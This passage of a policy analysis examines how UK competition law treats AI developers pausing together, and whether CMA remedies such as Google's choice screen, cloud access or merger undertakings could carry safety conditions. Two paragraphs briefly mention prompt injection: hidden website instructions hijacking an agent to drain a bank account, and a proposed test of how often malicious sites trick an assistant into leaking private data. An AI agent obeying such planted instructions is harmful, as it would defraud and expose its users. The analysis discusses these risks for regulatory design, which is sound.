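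In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme they called coordinated pausing. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and selling it and would alert the others, who would pause work on similar models. They would all resume only once they had met certain safety thresholds. This goes further than the joint delay above, because one company's failure would also stop its competitors' work.

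Felstead assesses four versions of the scheme under American law. The table adds how Chapter I would probably treat them.

| Version | What developers do | Risk under US law | Likely position in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low | Lawful if the decisions are truly separate |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to pause | High | Probably a restriction by object, which would need an exemption |
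| Mutual auditor | Each hires the same auditor and pauses if any developer's model fails | Lower, but still present | Probably a concerted practice if each knows the others have accepted the same terms |
| Legal requirement | They pause because a law tells them to | None | Outside the ban |

American law is harsher than British law on an agreement to pause because it condemns most agreements between competitors to restrict output without considering any justification. A safety justification might fail even if a court did consider it, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would endanger the public. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) mainly warns that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments and checks on compliance, also help to prove an illegal agreement. British law at least allows developers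 to argue for an exemption, though those in the joint delay example would probably fail to get one.

Most of these authors are discussing different kinds of cooperation, so they disagree less than they appear to. It is harder to tell whether fear of the law deters companies from legal cooperation. Felstead argued in Lawfare in March 2026 that the perception of legal risk can be enough to deter them. Anthropic gave this view some support in 2024 when it asked American regulators what cooperation they would permit. But companies may also use the law as an excuse. An open letter in 2023 called on every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months, and none did. Felstead attributes this to doubts that competitors would follow, and competition law would not have stopped any laboratory from pausing alone.

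For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of American specialists about agreements to slow the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a special exemption from competition law, but many wanted the authorities to publish guidance or respond quickly to individual proposals. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the respondents, so the answers are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

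### What the chief executives asked for

The question became more urgent on 12 September 2026, when the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

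Sam Altman of OpenAI put less weight on the legal problem, saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). He and Amodei can both be right, because only some kinds of cooperation are likely to need an exemption. Amodei had already committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This commitment does not restrict what either company sells, so it needs no exemption, but a joint limit on the rate of progress probably would need one.

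OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been in talks with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Private talks carry more legal risk than public essays. Discussing how to contain an agent would be lawful, but comparing release dates could break the law even if the companies agreed to nothing.

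Critics suspected that the companies wanted more than safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The suspicion has some basis, because a slower race would save the leading companies a lot of money, and an agreement that limited new models could protect them from smaller competitors. The conditions of an exemption therefore matter, because one that covered only a named test for a limited period would give companies much less to exploit than a general one.

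The companies signed a much milder agreement that month. On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, joined President Trump in a voluntary accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company would strengthen its internal controls, work with an independent auditor and set up a board committee to review the results. None of these steps requires a company to delay a model, so they raise little competition risk, but they also don't stop a company from releasing a model after a bad audit.

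By November Amodei was asking for legislation, including compulsory testing and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). If governments imposed the same limit on every developer, the companies would not need to agree on one.

### What the CMA and ministers could do

The American authorities opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors in February 2026, and Felstead reports that several responses asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argued in its response that collaboration can help competition, especially in AI. But it still counted limiting output and suppressing innovation as harms, so even this fairly permissive approach would not clearly allow a joint pause.

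Anthropic's request in 2024 and the responses to the 2026 inquiry all went to American authorities. The CMA could offer similar help in Britain without any new law. It could give informal guidance on a particular proposal, such as a plan to share incident reports, and publish its answer so that other companies could follow it. It could also say which kinds of agreement it would not investigate, as it did in March 2020, when it promised not to act against temporary cooperation that was clearly in the public interest and necessary to deal with pandemic shortages.

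The best model is the CMA's Green Agreements Guidance of October 2023, which explains how competitors may work together on environmental goals. Companies can bring a proposal to the CMA for an informal view. If they have been open about it and the CMA raises no concerns, it will not fine them, even if it later decides the agreement was unlawful. The Fairtrade Foundation and the conservation charity WWF have used this process.

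The guidance also addresses the problem that blocked the joint delay. For agreements that fight climate change, the CMA will count benefits to all UK consumers, including people who never buy the product. For other environmental agreements, such as those that protect wildlife, it counts only benefits to the customers concerned. If the CMA treated AI safety like climate change, the three developers could weigh the £200 million saved by everyone else against the £30 million cost of the delay.

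The CMA would need to explain why AI deserved the same treatment as climate change. It justified its approach to climate change partly by the scale of the threat, and one could argue the same for a catastrophe caused by AI. But it also relied on Britain's binding commitments to cut emissions, and Britain has no comparable commitment on AI. Guidance also does not bind the courts, so a customer could still sue the developers and cite the Supreme Court's ruling on card fees.

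Ministers could give firmer protection under Schedule 3 of the Competition Act, which lets the business secretary exclude an agreement from the Chapter I ban if there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". Earlier governments used this power for work on warships and complex weapons. In 2020 ministers used it to allow supermarkets to share information about stock and coordinate their opening hours, but not to share costs or prices.

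Another exclusion order from 2020 is a closer precedent for a pause, because it allowed a joint cut in output, as a pause would require. When cafés and restaurants closed, dairies had more milk than they could sell, and ministers let them cooperate to reduce production temporarily. An order for AI could specify the permitted test, require companies to register their agreement with the government, forbid them to discuss prices, and expire after a year.

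Neither guidance nor an exclusion order would protect the developers abroad. American companies would still have to consider American law, under which private claimants can recover three times their losses, and would face EU law if they sold in the EU. Britain could make it lawful for developers to agree to delay a model's UK release, but a pause in training would affect customers everywhere and could still breach foreign law.

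An exclusion order might still suit the present government better than a frontier AI law. An order would only permit developers to agree on testing, so it would not drive them out of Britain, as Reynolds fears a law would. But it could not make a reluctant developer join, or stop one from leaving when a competitor was about to overtake it. Askell and colleagues suggest that the American nuclear industry's system of mutual inspection has worked better than a similar scheme in the chemical industry because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear system and impose real penalties.

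## Could competition remedies carry safety conditions?

A competition remedy often gives other companies something valuable, such as access to a dominant firm's customers. The CMA could in principle attach safety conditions to that benefit. A developer that wanted it would then have a reason to accept outside tests that AISI cannot require.

### Places on Google's choice screen

The CMA will soon decide on a remedy that could carry such a condition. It wants Google to show people a choice screen, a list of search services from which they pick their default. Google already shows one on some new Android phones in Britain, but it does so voluntarily and includes no AI assistants. In January the CMA's *Consultation* (2026) proposed making the screen compulsory and extending it to Google's Chrome browser on computers, iPhones and iPads, which would add 15 to 35 million devices a year.

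On 23 September the CMA (2026) revised the plan so that AI assistants such as ChatGPT could appear on the choice screen. People would have to choose a service when they set up a new Android phone or Chrome, and would get a yearly reminder, which they could skip. They could also try a service for at least a week before committing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*. If more than 12 services qualified, the screen would show the five most popular and seven others that Google picked at random.

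A prominent place on this screen could be valuable. In EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026), the privacy-focused search engine DuckDuckGo says French users chose it three times as often once it had reached the top five. An AI developer might well let an outside laboratory test its model in return for a place.

The January draft did not ask for anything like that. To qualify, a service had to meet four criteria:

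- It searches the web and can handle the full range of things people use a search engine for.
- It gives people the experience they expect when they type into a search box or address bar.
- A significant proportion of UK users consider it a general search service.
- Its provider runs and markets it with general search as a core part of the service.

Google would review applications every six months "by reference only" to these criteria, so it could not have rejected an assistant for having a model that was good at helping hackers.

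A technology trade association asked at a meeting in February whether the criteria would cover consumer protection and security. The CMA replied that it expected they could, according to its official summary, *Search SMS* (2026). The September announcement mentions "technical and security requirements" for AI assistants, but not testing models for dangerous abilities. Koopman (2026) reported the next day, in *AI rivals not guaranteed spot on Google search screens under UK plans*, that the CMA was still consulting on the criteria.

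Security requirements for a search service would naturally protect the person searching. They might require an assistant to keep queries private and avoid sending people to fraudulent websites. An assistant could meet both requirements and still help a criminal write malicious software.

The September plan does contain one condition that helps other people, which would require any service on the screen to credit publishers fairly when it used their articles. OpenAI would therefore have to meet a standard of behaviour to benefit from a rule that binds Google, although the CMA has never designated OpenAI. A safety condition could work the same way. But the CMA justifies the crediting rule by its value to users, who could see where an answer came from, and it would need to justify a safety condition similarly.

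### What the companies argued

Google objects that AI assistants fall outside the search activity for which the CMA designated it. It also says the assistants could push rival search engines off the screen and send fewer readers to publishers' websites. Four respondents to the January consultation, including the publisher of the Guardian, had argued that the CMA could not sensibly leave Google's Gemini assistant out of the designation and then put other assistants on a search screen.

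The CMA can reasonably answer that the designation defines which of Google's services it can regulate, while the screen lists services that might replace Google Search. ChatGPT can be a substitute for Google Search even if most people use it for other things. OpenAI (2026) added in March that Google's own search service already uses AI models and an AI interface.

OpenAI supports including assistants but does not want Google to decide which of its competitors qualify. In March it asked for precise criteria, examples of services that would qualify, and a formal way to complain to the CMA. It also warned that technical requirements must not become a "proxy eligibility test" that favours Google. Google could also use a vague safety criterion to keep out ChatGPT.

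DuckDuckGo's main concern is how Google would measure popularity. For the first six months, the CMA proposes to count downloads from Google's app store. People download ChatGPT for many reasons besides search, so DuckDuckGo thinks counting downloads would favour large AI apps. All three companies were arguing about who would get customers, not about how dangerous the models might be. The News Media Association, which represents news publishers, did object to driving people towards "unregulated AI assistants", but mainly because of the effect on publishers and competition.

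One anonymous response, *Submission to the Competition and Markets Authority*, suggested separate screens for search engines and for chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. This would make it easier to set criteria that suit AI models, because traditional search engines would not have to meet them.

The CMA published the latest responses on 26 October. Wraight (2026) reported in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* that the CMA was still analysing them in early November. The CMA expects to decide by the end of 2026 and does not appear to have done so by early December.

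### Real risks and pretexts

Companies can easily cite security as a reason for keeping rivals out, because it is sometimes a valid one. When someone adds a rival's search extension to Chrome on a computer, Google shows a message that lets them change back. The CMA accepted that the message may be necessary to protect users' data, but thought it was unbalanced and might put people off switching. Its proposed rule would let Google keep the message as long as the presentation was fair.

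Apple has made the best-known security argument in the CMA's mobile cases. It has long required every browser on British iPhones to use WebKit, Apple's browser engine, which turns a website's code into a page. Apple says this lets it fix a flaw for all browsers at once. The CMA's 2022 study of mobile platforms did not find a material difference in overall security between WebKit and competing engines. In March 2025, after a later investigation of mobile browsers, the CMA concluded that Apple's policy harmed competition. Relying on a single engine also creates a security risk, because one flaw can expose every browser on the phone until Apple repairs it.

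Apple and Google similarly argue that reviewing apps and limiting access to sensitive functions protects people from malware and fraud. The CMA accepts app review as long as it does not favour Apple's or Google's own products. This condition keeps the protection but makes it harder for the companies to use security as a pretext for favouring themselves.

In these cases, the CMA in effect asks for evidence of the risk, checks how the firm treats its own products, and looks for a less restrictive safeguard. Suppose Apple refused to let a rival's AI agent operate other apps on an iPhone. Apple might say that criminals could hijack the agent with hidden instructions on a website and empty the owner's bank account. This is a real danger for AI agents. But if Apple's own assistant could make payments after the owner confirmed them, the CMA could reasonably ask why the rival's agent could not do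 the same.

Apple might offer access to any agent that passed a test for resistance to hijacking. The CMA could accept that as a genuine safety condition, provided Apple's assistant took the same test. The CMA would have more reason to be suspicious if Apple wrote the test, marked it and kept the results secret.

The European Union has tried something similar with browsers. Since March 2024 it has required Apple to allow other browser engines on iPhones. Apple lets browser makers use them only if they meet security conditions, such as publishing a policy for reporting flaws and fixing them quickly. More than a year later, no major browser maker had released its own engine on the iPhone. The browser makers mainly blamed Apple's other terms, such as having to make a separate app for the EU. A company can therefore impose reasonable security conditions together with terms that keep rivals out.

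### How open banking did it

The CMA has attached a safety condition to a competition remedy before. In 2017 it ordered the nine largest banks in Great Britain and Northern Ireland to let customers share their account data with other companies. A budgeting app could then show someone all their accounts in one place, and a new lender could check their income without asking for paper statements. But a dishonest company could use the data to commit fraud, and a careless one could let thieves steal it.

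Companies that want to collect this data therefore need permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and they connect to the banks through a common system with its own security standards. These conditions made the remedy work better, because few people would have shared their bank records with companies that nobody had checked. The CMA also did not have to decide which companies were fit to handle the data, because the FCA had its own statute and staff and could refuse permission.

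Open banking shows that safety and competition can support each other when customers are the people at risk. Frontier AI has no regulator equivalent to the FCA that can keep an unsafe developer out of the market.

### The test a condition must pass

Under current law, a safety condition would have to meet three requirements. It must either help solve the competition problem or prevent harm that the solution itself would cause. It must serve a purpose that the relevant Act permits. For a designated firm, that means fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency, and in a merger or market investigation it means remedying a loss of competition or its effects on customers. It must also be proportionate.

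The choice screen consultation shows how the CMA assesses whether a rule is proportionate. The CMA asks whether the rule would achieve its aim, whether it is more onerous than necessary, whether a lighter rule would work equally well, and whether its disadvantages are out of proportion to the aim. It estimates costs and benefits in money where it can.

A privacy test for AI assistants on the choice screen would probably be lawful. The screen is meant to further the open choices objective, and the CMA is relying on its power to make Google present options so that users can decide "in their own best interests". An assistant that leaked people's searches would not serve those interests, and a few bad experiences could send people back to Google.

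A condition requiring a test for whether a model could help make a biological weapon would probably fail. The test has little to do with choosing a search service, and most of the people it would protect are not choosing one. The condition would also work poorly, because anyone could still download an assistant from an app store after it was kept off Google's list.

The CMA has more freedom to permit a safety condition than to demand one. If it orders a dominant firm to supply its rivals on fair terms, it has to decide which terms are fair, and it could decide that the firm may reasonably refuse a customer that poses a serious danger to other people. The CMA would then be defining the limits of a competition duty, which is its job. It would have a much weaker legal basis for ordering the firm to cut off dangerous customers that the firm was willing to serve.

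### Computing power for developers that pass

Suppose the CMA designated a large cloud company and found that it was charging independent AI developers unfair prices for computing power. The CMA could require the company to supply these developers on fair and reasonable terms, but only those whose latest model had passed an outside evaluation.

The link to competition would be weak if the evaluation covered only dangers to the public. Unfair prices harm developers, and testing their models for dangerous abilities does not make the prices fairer. The CMA could argue that cheaper computing power would bring more developers to the frontier, so the condition would prevent harm that the remedy would otherwise cause. That argument has some merit, since this is the access remedy most likely to speed up the race. But the harm would fall mainly on the public, so the condition would be hard to justify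 under the purpose requirement.

A permissive version would be easier to defend. It would let the cloud company refuse a developer that failed the evaluation, but only if the company held its own models to the same standard. The CMA can stop a designated firm from discriminating between its own products and its rivals', so this version has a clear competition purpose. It would also give the cloud company a reason to have its own models tested. However, a company that preferred the revenue could serve everyone and skip the tests.

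Requiring a safety evaluation before a developer can rent computing power could also be disproportionate for new developers, which need that power to train a first model and so have nothing to evaluate. The CMA could let every developer rent a modest amount first and require it to pass the evaluation before renting more. Even then, a developer that failed could go to another cloud company or a data centre abroad, unless those suppliers used the same test.

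No such rule is imminent, because the CMA shelved its cloud investigations in March 2026. It would first have to reopen them or investigate the whole market.

### Merger clearance with safety undertakings

In merger cases, companies can give undertakings, which are legally binding promises that address the CMA's concerns. Suppose two frontier developers want to merge, and the CMA finds that business customers would have too few alternatives. It might also find that the merged company could cut the testing that protects those customers' data and still keep their business. An undertaking to keep up that testing would address a harm from the merger.

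An undertaking to guard the model against misuse by terrorists would be harder to justify, because customers' ability to switch to a rival has little effect on how well a developer does this. If the CMA finds no substantial loss of competition, it must clear the merger unconditionally, however careless the buyer is. The CMA has examined five AI partnerships, and none reached the remedies stage.

The CMA has traditionally preferred to block a harmful merger or make the companies sell assets, because a promise about future behaviour needs years of monitoring. But it sometimes accepts such a promise. In December 2024 it allowed Vodafone and Three to merge their British mobile businesses after they promised to upgrade their network over eight years. The CMA thought a better network would make the merged company a stronger competitor, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, helps check that the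 companies keep their promise. An AI merger could follow this model if the companies promised to improve a service that customers were paying for, but the CMA would need a technical body to help check compliance, as Ofcom does.

Merging companies could also use safety to support their case. The Enterprise Act lets the CMA consider benefits to customers, such as higher quality or more innovation, when it chooses a remedy. Two developers might argue that together they could afford a much better safety team. They would have to show that customers would benefit and that they were unlikely to achieve the same benefit without merging. The second would be difficult to show, since either company could hire more safety researchers or share research with the other.

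### A duty to publish test results

Publishing evaluations is the easiest of these designs to fit into current law. A designated firm might already have to publish evaluations that help its users make informed decisions. The choice screen could extend this duty to companies that the CMA has not designated.

The January draft would make Google show "clear, accurate and balanced information" just before people choose a search service. At the February meeting, participants asked how the CMA would use this page to warn people about tangible risks. The CMA said it wanted a short description of each service and did not want to overwhelm anyone. It was also researching what people would need to know if AI services appeared on the list.

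This page could include each assistant's result in a standard test, such as how many times in 1,000 attempts a malicious website tricked it into revealing private information. To get a place on the page, an assistant would have to take the test, just as it would have to credit publishers. The link to competition would be strong, because people need to compare services to choose well between them. An independent laboratory should run the test, since neither Google nor the assistant's developer could be neutral.

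The rule would cost little and leave people free to choose a service with a poor result. This helps with proportionality but makes the rule weaker as a safety measure. Like any duty to inform users, it would also fail to address most dangers to the public.

| Design | Link to the competition problem | Permitted purpose | Proportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power only for developers that pass an evaluation | Weak, unless the remedy itself creates the danger | Doubtful if compulsory; better if the supplier may choose to apply it | Difficult for new developers and easy to avoid abroad |
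| Merger clearance with safety undertakings | Strong only if the merger would reduce safety for customers | Yes for customers; no for the wider public | Possible, but needs years of monitoring |
| Published test results | Strong for risks that affect a user's choice | Yes, for those risks | Likely, because the cost is low and users stay free to choose |

In all three designs, a condition becomes harder to justify the more the danger affects the public rather than customers. Rewording a remedy cannot solve this, so a condition aimed at catastrophic risks would need a change in the law.

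### A public interest ground for AI safety

Ministers could add AI safety to the public interest grounds on which they may intervene in a merger. They could model it on the existing media ground on genuine commitment to broadcasting standards. The new ground might be the need for anyone who controls a highly capable AI model to maintain adequate safeguards. Ministers could then demand safety undertakings even if a merger did not harm competition.

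Adding a new ground for intervention would be the quickest of the possible reforms, because it needs an order that Parliament approves instead of a new Act. Ministers can intervene before the ground exists, as long as they add it soon afterwards. They did this in September 2008, when Lloyds TSB agreed to buy HBOS and financial stability was not yet a ground. In June 2020 they added the public health ground within days of announcing it.

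Ministers could use the new ground only when there is a merger, and most frontier models are likely to appear without one. Ministers also already have national security powers over AI deals, so the new ground would mainly help with dangers that are hard to describe as threats to national security, such as a medical model that gives bad advice to millions of people. The new ground might also make investors nervous at a time when ministers want merger decisions to be more predictable.

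### AISI as a statutory adviser

Parliament could give AISI a legal duty to advise the CMA on cases that involve frontier models. There is a precedent in health care. Under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, the CMA had to notify Monitor, then the regulator of NHS foundation trusts, when it investigated a merger involving one of them. Monitor had to advise it on how the merger might benefit patients. The CMA made the decision, but it did not have to assess the effects on care alone.

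AISI could do the same for AI. In the merger example above, it could say whether the two companies' tests protected customers' data and what an undertaking should require. Giving AISI a statutory function would also ease the limits on what the CMA can share with it. This might be the most useful part of the reform, and it would cost very little.

But better advice would not widen the purposes for which the CMA can act. If AISI warned that a developer's new model could help someone create a dangerous virus, the CMA could not block a merger for that reason. The advice would have more effect alongside a public interest ground, because ministers could then act on the advice. Ofcom already reports to ministers on the public interest in media mergers, so the arrangement would be familiar.

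AISI might not welcome the role. Developers give it early access to their models partly because it cannot punish them, and they might share less if its findings could end up in a merger case. Parliament could limit this risk by letting AISI use only information that the CMA had obtained for the case, which would keep its voluntary tests separate. But the same scientists would work on both the case and the voluntary tests, and they could not forget what they had learned from the tests.

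### A safety duty on the CMA

The most ambitious reform would make safety part of the CMA's purpose. Other British regulators already combine several aims. Ofcom's main duty covers the interests of citizens as well as consumers, so it can consider people affected by a service they don't buy. The FCA must protect consumers and the integrity of the financial system, and promote competition.

Adding safety to the CMA's general duty would achieve little by itself, because a general duty guides how a regulator uses its powers but does not enlarge them. The CMA would still have to find a substantial loss of competition to block a merger, and a conduct requirement would still have to serve one of the digital markets regime's three objectives. Parliament would also have to add a safety objective to that regime and include safety testing in the list of permitted requirements.

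Even with those changes, the CMA could impose safety tests only on a firm with substantial and entrenched market power. A small laboratory with a dangerous model would not be covered unless Parliament also changed the conditions for designation. Parliament would then have written much of a frontier AI law inside a competition statute, and passing a separate law would be simpler.

If the government introduces the Competition Reform Bill, it could include some of these amendments. A broad new duty would fit badly with the bill's aims of speed and predictability, but a duty for AISI to advise the CMA would be easier to add.

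### Would safety conditions protect the largest firms?

The CMA warned in 2024 that burdensome AI rules could shut out small firms. A safety condition in a competition remedy could have the same effect. A £2 million evaluation would take 0.05 per cent of the budget of a developer that spends £4 billion a year, but 10 per cent of the budget of one that spends £20 million. If the smaller developer gives up, the remedy will have failed to help the kind of rival it was meant for.

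Europe's data protection law gives some evidence that this can happen. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after the law took effect in May 2018, the websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent, and the market for those suppliers became 17 per cent more concentrated. Google lost less business than its smaller competitors. The number of suppliers recovered by the end of that year, so the study shows a short-term effect but doesn't establish a longer-term one.

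The condition would be less burdensome if it depended on the model's abilities. A cheap first check could identify models with no dangerous abilities, and only the rest would need the full evaluation. Exempting small companies would be less safe, because a small company can make a dangerous model by adapting one that a larger company has released. The government could instead pay for small developers' tests.

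The danger is greatest when the dominant firm applies the condition itself. Google would decide which competitors qualified for the choice screen and report its decisions to the CMA, so OpenAI wants prompt oversight. But the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, warned that too much transparency could force Google to reveal its internal processes. Having an independent evaluator decide instead would address both concerns, because the evaluator could publish its criteria without revealing Google's internal processes.

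A condition can also work against the largest firms. If a cloud company could require an evaluation only when its own models took the same one, it would gain no advantage from setting an unreasonable standard. The objection therefore justifies designing conditions carefully, but not rejecting them all.

### Who would set the standard, and who would escape it?

The CMA has little experience of judging AI models. It told the February meeting that it was not best placed to take an active role in designing the choice screen, and a test for dangerous abilities is much harder to design than a list of search engines. It could hire outside experts or rely on AISI, as it relies on Ofcom to help monitor the mobile merger. Experts can measure how often a model helps with an attack, but someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable, and Britain has given nobody that responsibility for frontier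 AI.

Conditions on access would cover more companies than the CMA's direct powers do. The choice screen rule would bind only Google, but OpenAI, Perplexity and any other applicant for a place on the screen would have to meet its criteria. However, a developer that did not need the access could ignore the conditions. Google has its own data centres, so a condition on renting computing power would not affect it. A company that published its model's weights for anyone to download would have no use for a place on a choice screen. The developers that depended most on the remedy would be under the most pressure to comply, and there is no reason to think they would have the most dangerous models.

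A deeper problem is that one remedy would have to serve two aims, competition and safety. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen argued in 1952 that a government generally needs at least as many policy instruments as it has targets. If a remedy could bring five new developers into a market and two failed the safety evaluation, the condition would have worked, but customers would gain three new suppliers instead of five. If all five passed, customers would get the full benefit of competition, but the condition might have changed nothing.

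A regulator that wants more competitors would have a reason to set an easy safety test. If it cared more about safety, it might set a test so strict that the remedy helped nobody. The CMA would also find it hard to explain a mixed result convincingly, since it could use either goal to excuse poor results on the other.

Regulators with several aims can still make decisions, as the FCA does, but Parliament gave the FCA separate tools for its separate aims, including the power to refuse a company permission to operate. In open banking, the FCA could turn away an unsafe company without having to consider how many competitors the banks would face.
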